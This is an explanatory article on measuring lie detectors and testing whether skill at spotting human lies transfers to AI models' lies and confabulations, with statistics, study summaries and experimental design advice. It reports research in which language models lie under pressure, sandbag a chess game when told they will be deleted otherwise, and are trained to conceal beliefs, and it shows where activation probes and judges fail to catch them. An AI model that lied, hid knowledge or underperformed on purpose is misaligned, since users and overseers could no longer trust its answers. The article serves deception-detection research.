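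Since bias shifts so easily, researchers who build lie detectors often report AUROC, which depends only on how a detector ranks statements. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve shows the hit rate at every false-alarm rate as the cut-off for calling something a lie moves from strict to lenient. If s is the detector's score, the area under the curve equals

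AUROC = P(s for a random lie > s for a random honest statement) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Suppose a detector scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest statements at 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs, the lie has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

On this scale, the d′ of 0.2 for untrained people becomes 0.56, and an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.3.

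AUROC doesn't change with the base rate or the cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. But anyone who uses a detector has to choose a cut-off, usually before knowing what kind of lie will turn up. A detector can generally score a new kind of lie above true statements and still flag none of the lies, because every score in the new setting falls below the cut-off.

### Detectors trained on models' own lies

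Human lies and model errors differ in who is speaking and in whether the speaker knows the statement is false, so it helps to know how well a detector transfers when neither factor changes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They put open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, into 12 settings that encourage lying and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. In one setting, a model reads in its prompt that it will be deleted if its chess rating rises above a limit, and it then picks a bad move. Other settings use MASK's pressure prompts or a user who holds a false opinion.

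The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer the question "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and honest answers. On the types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model. Neither further training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

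Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. One trained on models that falsely claimed they couldn't draw pictures with text characters also worked on the chess setting, where models again hid an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting. If that is right, a trained judge can fail when the kind of lie changes, even if the speaker is always a model and the experimenter regards every falsehood as knowing.

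The labels make this result harder to interpret. Hopkins and colleagues asked each model the same question with and without pressure, then had GPT-5 review the cases where the answers conflicted. The review changed about 25% of the labels. For one form of agreement with the model's own earlier statements, 46% of the labels were unstable. The researchers checked GPT-5 against one human annotator, usually on ten examples per category, and agreement ranged from 60% to 100%.

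Some of the supposed lies may be confabulations. In one setting, examples in the prompt teach the model that a star marks the right answer. The star then appears beside a wrong answer, and the model chooses that answer and gives a reason that doesn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled such explanations as lies but suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause of the choice, in which case the model isn't hiding anything. Detectors missed some of these explanations even after training on them.

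A lie detector also has a different task from a judge of truth. Under the instructions for GPT-5, honest mistakes are not lies, so a detector that learned this rule perfectly would let every confabulation pass. Its hit rate on confabulations would be no higher than its false-alarm rate on true answers, even though it was doing its task correctly. (The instructions are not fully consistent, because they also count statements that contradict known facts as lies and tell the reviewer not to infer intent.) CriticGPT, by contrast, was trained to find bugs whether or not their author knew about them. An experimenter who wants a judge to catch both lies and confabulations should therefore label training statements by whether they are true, and record the speaker's knowledge separately.

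Large models did well without special training. When Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B about a conversation, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. Most models also did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. A judge that reads a conversation from outside needs no insight into its own workings, and it can detect a prompt that gives the speaker a reason to lie, though ordinary confabulations usually occur without such a prompt.

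### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on lies induced by prompts in 31 open-weight models, and all four worked better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on models trained to hide a behaviour or a belief, such as the Qwen models that denied knowing the user's gender. Three of the detectors use the model's activations or probabilities. The Apollo probe reads activations and was trained on true and false statements under honest and dishonest instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations while the model answers whether it lied. The third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the statement and compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

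The table gives median results for the same base models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest statements judged honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

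The Apollo probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers three times out of four, but its classifications were close to chance because its cut-off did not suit the new material. Cooney and colleagues had set the cut-off to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

To find out whether training or the type of lie had caused the decline, they also prompted ordinary models with the same instructions to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on these prompted lies too, so the type of lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that its decline came from training the model to lie. All of these lies belong in the cell for knowing model lies.

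The fourth detector was another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation, including the speaker's written reasoning but not the system prompt. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage over most readers of a chatbot's answers, who don't see the reasoning, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. For example, it could read "I do know the user is female" just before the speaker's denial.

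Earlier work had found similar failures. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses by four open-weight models. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the best detector overall in the original tests was a model that read the conversation, while probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions performed close to chance on most of the seven datasets. Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts what the model consistently says without pressure. It therefore tests whether detectors transfer between kinds of knowing lies by models, and it excludes hallucinations.

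### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

The judge that read conversations failed on one dataset in Liars' Bench, where the prompt asks a model whether it knows the answer to a question about hazardous science. Some denials are honest, but others are lies because the model's earlier answers show that it does know. Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly the same reply, "I do not know the answer.", in 78 lies and 112 honest responses. A judge that reads only those replies cannot tell them apart, so its AUROC on them is 0.5 regardless of training.

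A careless test would hide this limit. In the full dataset for Llama, 125 of 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of 2,000 honest responses. A rule that flags every denial has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, which gives

AUROC = (0.90 + 0.93)/2 ≈ 0.92

The rule can't tell a false denial from a true one, even though it looks excellent. Al Zami and colleagues found that one of their own detectors worked much like this rule. They had built it by comparing a model's activations when it played characters who deny what they know with its activations when it played honest characters. The detector flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials.

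To test whether a model's activations reveal knowledge that its wording does not, the researchers had Claude Opus, a separate AI model, write 60 questions that the model under study could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denial after every question and subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. The resulting direction in the model's activations should indicate whether it has the answer. Any direction can separate two groups of responses to some extent by chance, so they compared this one with 1,000 random directions. The table shows how well it separated lies from honest denials with the same wording (for Gemma, only the opening sentence was the same).

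| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction | Upper end of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

At least for Llama and Mistral, a model's internal state can contain evidence that its reply lacks. The Qwen result is marginal, and the Gemma test had only 34 lies. Even in the clearer results, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the kind of question asked instead of whether the model knew the answer. A judge who could see the questions might use the same clue by guessing which ones a model could probably answer.

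When deceptive and non-deceptive answers have identical wording, a judge of honesty is more limited than a judge of truth. If a model gives the wrong date in "The bridge opened in 1911", a judge with a reliable record of the opening can reject the answer whether the model lied or confabulated. But a judge needs evidence about the model itself to check the claim "I do not know the answer", such as how the model answers when someone asks the hazardous question directly.

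## Designing a transfer test and reading its result

Nobody has run the following experiment with human judges. Experimenters would randomly assign people to practise on human lies, to practise on model confabulations, or to spend the same time on an unrelated task. Everyone would then judge new statements of all four kinds: human lies, honest human mistakes, knowing model lies and model confabulations.

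Each cell also needs true statements from the same speakers under the same conditions, so that the false-alarm rate can be calculated. For human lies, these controls come from people who drew the true side of a question and argued for it. For knowing model lies, they come from the same model, given a prompt that differs only in which answer the model has to defend. For mistakes and confabulations, they are the correct answers that the same people and model gave when nobody assigned them a side.

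*An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for the training. In a course using 64 headlines, people studied labelled examples of true and false headlines, then classified a mixture with immediate feedback. Results varied across three experiments with 1,135 people. There was weak evidence that the course helped in the first experiment. It helped less when the researchers added badges for good performance, perhaps because the headlines got harder and people could see themselves doing worse. The course clearly worked when the hard headlines came first.

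The group trained on human lies and the group trained on model confabulations should follow the same schedule and see the same share of falsehoods, so that neither comes to expect more falsehoods than the other. The experimenter also has to confirm that each group gets better at detecting the kind of falsehood it practised on. If people who practised on human lies are no better than untrained people at catching new human lies, they have no skill to transfer, and their results on confabulations are not evidence about transfer.

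If the practice did work, the pattern of gains across the four cells suggests what the judges learned.

| Where judges trained on human lies tell true from false better than untrained judges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Human lies only | They learned something particular to human liars, or to the training material |
| Human lies and knowing model lies | They learned signs of concealment |
| Human lies and honest human mistakes | They learned signs of falsehood in human writing that don't depend on what the writer knew |
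| All four cells | They learned to check or weigh the content |

### Matching the statements

The simplest way to match topics is to build every cell from the same questions. Suppose a model confabulates that a bridge opened in 1913, when the right answer is 1911. The experimenter can assign 1913 to a human liar and prompt a model that has the right date to argue for 1913. These three cells then contain the same false claim and differ only in how it is presented. The experimenter can't assign an honest mistake, so that cell may have to use a different wrong date.

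Assigning people specific falsehoods makes their lies less typical, because human liars tend to avoid claims that someone could check, and a liar who has to defend a particular date can't do that. A second batch of lies, in which people choose their own falsehoods, would show how much the choice of claim matters.

No judge should see the same question twice, because two different dates for the same bridge would reveal that at least one is false. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids this with a Latin square, a rotation in which every version of every item appears equally often. The experiment used 54 questions, each with a correct answer, a slightly wrong one and a badly wrong one. Each participant saw nine questions, each in only one version. The transfer test has eight versions of each question, one true and one false for each cell, so a judge who reads 80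 questions would see ten in each version. The order should be random, because quiz takers in a study by Liu and colleagues grew warier of a model within ten questions.

Researchers should fix the length of statements in advance by asking every speaker for, say, 80 to 100 words. Each false statement should contain only one false claim, so that longer statements don't include more errors.

The experimenter should match lies and confabulations on the difficulty of the questions, measured by asking people who haven't read any speaker's text to choose between the right and the wrong answer. Matching them on how often judges in a pilot study caught them would remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure. The type of error should also be balanced across cells. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), participants judged 120 items with 84% accuracy and did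 slightly better on errors about relations between things than on errors about a thing's attributes.

Access to evidence has to be the same across the conditions being compared, but it is also worth varying as a separate factor. In *Catch Me if You Search*, participants saw answers alone, with three fixed search results, or with a search they could run themselves. If training on human lies improves judgements of confabulations only when judges can search, the judges have probably learned to check claims. If training helps equally without a search, they are using something in the text or their own knowledge.

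### Hiding who wrote the text

Judges should not learn which statements come from people and which from models until the test is over. Identical fonts and layout help, and so does a fixed delay before each text appears. But judges may still recognize the source from the prose. An editor can reduce this problem by rewriting every statement in one plain style.

The editor has to rewrite every statement, true and false, human and model. Rewriting only some of them can add clues about whether a person or a model wrote each one, which the rewriting was supposed to remove. This happened with the paraphrased news in the experiment by Su, Zhuo and colleagues. The editor shouldn't know which statements are false, and someone should check afterwards that the rewriting didn't change any claims.

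Rewriting can remove useful cues. If liars leave out details and confabulating models supply them, an editor who evens out the detail deletes a real difference between the cells. Hedges in a model's answer might also be a useful cue. Some judges should therefore read the originals. If a skill works on the originals but not on the rewritten versions, it depended on style, though the comparison can't show whether that style helped judges identify the author or the falsehood.

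A separate group of readers can test whether the disguise worked by guessing who wrote each text. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. Fifty participants read 20 dialogues between a doctor and a patient, ten with human patients and ten in which an AI system answered the same doctor's lines. Half the participants received a written hint about how to tell the human and AI patients apart. The hint is useful because readers who can't identify the author without help may not know what to look for, so their failure doesn't establish that the texts are indistinguishable.

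### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Judges who practised on human lies take the test, with these results.

| Statements | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human lies and their true controls | 70% | 20% |
| Model confabulations and their true controls | 45% | 20% |

Sensitivity, the ability to tell false statements from true ones, is again

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

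In a spreadsheet, z is the inverse normal function. The calculation gives

human lies: 0.52 − (−0.84) = 1.37

model confabulations: −0.13 − (−0.84) = 0.72

The last digit was computed before rounding. If judges had to pick the false statement from a pair of one true and one false statement, these values would correspond to about 83% and 69% correct.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, also describe a measure of response bias, the general tendency to answer one way or the other:

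c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2

A positive c here means that the judges lean towards answering "true". In the example, c is 0.16 for the human statements and 0.48 for the model's, even though the judges flagged the same share of true statements in both sets. The values differ because c is the distance between the judges' cut-off and the midpoint between the average true and average false statement, and that midpoint moves when false statements look more like true ones. A study should report both raw rates along with d′ and c.

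The fall from 1.37 to 0.72 could mean that the training failed to transfer, or that confabulations are harder for everyone to detect. Deciding between these explanations requires results from the untrained judges, and two invented sets of those results lead to opposite conclusions. The false-alarm rate is 20% throughout.

| Untrained judges | Hit rate on human lies | Gain in d′ from training | Hit rate on confabulations | Gain in d′ from training |
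|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility A | 55% | 0.40 | 45% | 0 |
| Possibility B | 55% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 |

Nothing transferred in possibility A, while everything transferred in possibility B, even though the trained judges still miss more than half of the confabulations. If judges who practised on confabulations gain 0.80 on them, a gain of 0.40 from practice on human lies is half the gain from direct practice.

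d′ is independent of response bias only if the impressions that true and false statements make on a judge follow normal distributions with the same spread. Confabulations could easily violate this assumption, for instance if some are absurd and others flawless. Ratings can reveal the violation, which yes-or-no verdicts can't. If judges rate each statement from 1 (certainly true) to 6 (certainly false), each cutoff between ratings gives a pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Stanislaw and Todorov show that plotting the z scores of the hit rates against those of the false-alarm rates gives a line whose slope is the spread for true statements divided by the spread for false ones. If the slope is far from 1, the area under the ROC curve is a better measure than d′.

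The other problem is that a judge who catches all 20 lies has a hit rate of 100%, which makes z infinite. One remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of false and true statements. This changes 20 out of 20 to 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

### From the test to ordinary use

In the test, half of the human statements are lies. When a judge calls one of them false, the chance that she is right is

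0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 78%

Now suppose that she reads a model's answers in ordinary use, and that 5% of them are confabulated. Her "false" verdicts are then right

0.05 × 0.45 / (0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 11%

of the time. Out of 2,000 answers, she catches 45 of the 100 confabulations and wrongly rejects 380 of the 1,900 true answers.

Most of this drop comes from the difference in base rates and has nothing to do with transfer. If half of the model's answers were confabulated, the judge's "false" verdicts would be right 69% of the time, and if only 5% of the human statements were lies, they would be right 16% of the time. A report that blamed confabulations for the difference between 78% and 11% would be badly wrong. The low figure still matters to anyone who plans to use such judges, because they would reject eight or nine good answers for each bad one they caught.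 The calculation also assumes that the judge doesn't change her habits, but after a long run of true answers she would probably become more trusting, with fewer false alarms and fewer hits.

### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to distinguish a hit rate of 70% in one training group from 60% in another. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test. With p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.6 and their average p̄ = 0.65, the number of judgements of false statements in each group is

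n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 356

Testing transfer means checking whether the gain from training is smaller on confabulations than on human lies. This comparison needs more judgements because it combines four values of d′, each with its own sampling error. By the same standards, distinguishing possibility A in the example from equal gains in both cells requires roughly 720 judgements of false statements and 720 of true ones for each group in each cell.

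All these figures assume that the judgements are independent, as though 356 people had each judged a different statement. In practice each judge reads many statements. A suspicious judge is suspicious every time, so her twentieth verdict adds less information than a new judge's first. If each judge gives m verdicts and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

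1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 verdicts per judge and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 694 judgements instead of 356, which takes 35 judges instead of 18.

Reusing statements causes a similar problem, which more judges can't solve. Suppose, in another invented example, that the experimenter compares 20 lies with 20 confabulations, and that hit rates for individual statements have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points within each cell. Even with unlimited judges, she would have only a 56% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, because her 20 confabulations might happen to be easy ones. She would need at least 36 statements of each kind to raise that chance to 80%. Building both cells from the same questions helps somewhat, because the cells then share some of the variation.

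Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, derive this limit for a family of designs. They write that many researchers assume a study will always have enough power if it has enough participants, and they cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to respond to. When the two numbers are very unequal, increasing the smaller one usually raises power more. With 300 judges and 10 statements, adding ten statements would typically help much more than adding ten judges. If reading is tiring, different groups of judges can read different sets of statements, so the study can include more statements without giving any judge more to read.

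Ignoring the variation between statements also produces false positives. An experimenter who averages each judge's verdicts and runs an ordinary t-test treats her statements as the only ones of interest. Her result may hold for the 20 confabulations she used but not for 20 others. Judd and colleagues think many failed replications in psychology have this cause. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that a replication use new stimuli, and often more of them, as well as new participants.

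A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of repetition. It estimates the average effects of interest together with the random differences between judges and between statements. For yes-or-no verdicts, one version is

z(P) = a + dX + u + wX + v

where P is the probability that a particular judge calls a particular statement false, and X is 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true. For a typical judge and statement, a is z of the false-alarm rate and d is d′. The other terms are random: u is how suspicious this judge is, w is how much better or worse than average she is at telling true from false, and v is how false this statement looks to everyone. To test transfer, the experimenter lets a and d differ between training groups and cells, then asks whether the gain in d is smaller for confabulations.

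No simple formula gives the sample size for a mixed-effects model. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 participants and 40 stimuli, but their advice is for experiments that measure reaction times. A safer method is to run a pilot study, estimate how much judges and statements vary, and simulate the full experiment at several sample sizes.

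When the judge is a trained classifier, the experimenter should train several copies and count each as one judge. Running one copy on 10,000 statements gives a precise estimate of that copy's accuracy, but another copy trained from a different random start or on a different sample of lies might learn different cues.

### Results that mislead

If a judge is only recognising a model's prose, her false-alarm rate on the model's true answers rises along with her hit rate, but she rarely flags true human statements as false.

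Researchers can easily mistake general suspicion for skill at spotting falsehoods, as research on *Bad News* shows. This online game teaches players the tricks of misinformation by having them spread it. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players had become more inclined to call all news false but no better at telling the two apart.

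Researchers still disagree about whether training improves discrimination. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues) reports that adding practice with feedback does improve it, although the gain in one experiment was only 0.06 standard deviations. Asking judges whether they feel more capable won't help settle the question, because in *Training to detect what?* (Masip, Alonso and colleagues, 2009) people became more confident whether the course had pushed them towards "lie" or towards "truth".

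If judges take one set of statements before training and another afterwards, an easier second set will look like learning. Iyengar and colleagues tested the game *Bad News* on 1,002 people in India, who all saw one set of headlines before playing and a second set afterwards. Discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, far more than in most other studies of the game. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the design with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant improvement in discrimination.

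This doesn't prove that easy headlines caused the original gain, because discrimination also failed to improve among participants who saw the headlines in the original order. The two samples also differed. But a gain that appears in one order and reverses in the other would be clear evidence that the items differ in difficulty. If an untrained group's scores rise as much as the trained group's, that suggests the same problem.

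A judge with prior knowledge of the correct answer needs no skill at reading speakers. In the first evaluation of the game *Bad News*, the true headlines had been widely covered, and people rated them close to the top of the scale before playing, which left no room to measure a change. The researchers invented the fake headlines, so nobody could have seen them before. Prior knowledge is affecting the results if people can pick the right answer after seeing only the question, or if a gain disappears on obscure topics.

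Experimenters can also ask judges how they reached each verdict. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 327 Americans said after each headline whether they had relied on a guess, intuition, familiarity, prior knowledge, a rule or something else. They reported using a rule they could describe only 6% of the time, although they distinguished true from false headlines well. Judges in a transfer test may likewise be unable to explain what they learned, but experimenters can run a second analysis that excludes the verdicts judges attributed to prior knowledge.

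Collections of natural errors often contain only those that a user or rater noticed, as with the natural bugs in the CriticGPT experiments. The invented 45% hit rate on confabulations used earlier could be the average of two equally common types: obvious ones, which judges catch 70% of the time, and subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. If the experimenter had collected only confabulations that an earlier reader with the same abilities had caught, 78% of them would be obvious. The judges' hit rate would then be 59% and d′ would be 1.07 instead of 0.72, so much of the apparent failure to transfer would disappear.

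This problem shows up as a lower hit rate when an answer key or a hidden test, rather than a reader, identifies the errors. To avoid it, researchers can choose the questions and set the correct answers before testing the model, then keep every wrong answer it gives.

### A checklist for published studies

1. What evidence shows that the liars knew the truth and that the confabulating model did not? An instruction to argue for the wrong side is not enough, and the study should say how many cases it could not settle.

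2. Who produced the true statements? They should come from the same speakers as the false ones, with the same instructions and about the same length.

3. How did the researchers find the model's errors? Look for a fixed set of questions with known answers.

4. Does the study report a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each kind of falsehood? If it gives only accuracy and the hit rate, and half the statements were false, the false-alarm rate is 1 + hit rate − 2 × accuracy. With 60% accuracy and a hit rate of 75%, it is 55%.

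5. Did an untrained group take the same test, and did the training improve judgements of new falsehoods of the kind it covered?

6. Could judges tell people from models? A study that never asked them, or another group of readers, has not ruled it out.

7. What could the judges consult? Results from judges with the source text in front of them don't apply to users without it.

8. How many different statements, speakers and models did the researchers use, and did the analysis allow for differences between statements as well as between judges? Four hundred judges who all read the same ten answers are still a study of ten answers.

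9. How wide is the interval around the difference? With 100 true and 100 false statements per cell, all judged independently, the gap of 0.65 in d′ in the worked example has a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 1.18. A small study that finds "no significant difference" between lies and confabulations has not shown that skill transfers.

10. What share of answers will be false where someone plans to use the judges? Recalculate how often a "false" verdict would be right at that share before relying on any accuracy figure from the test.
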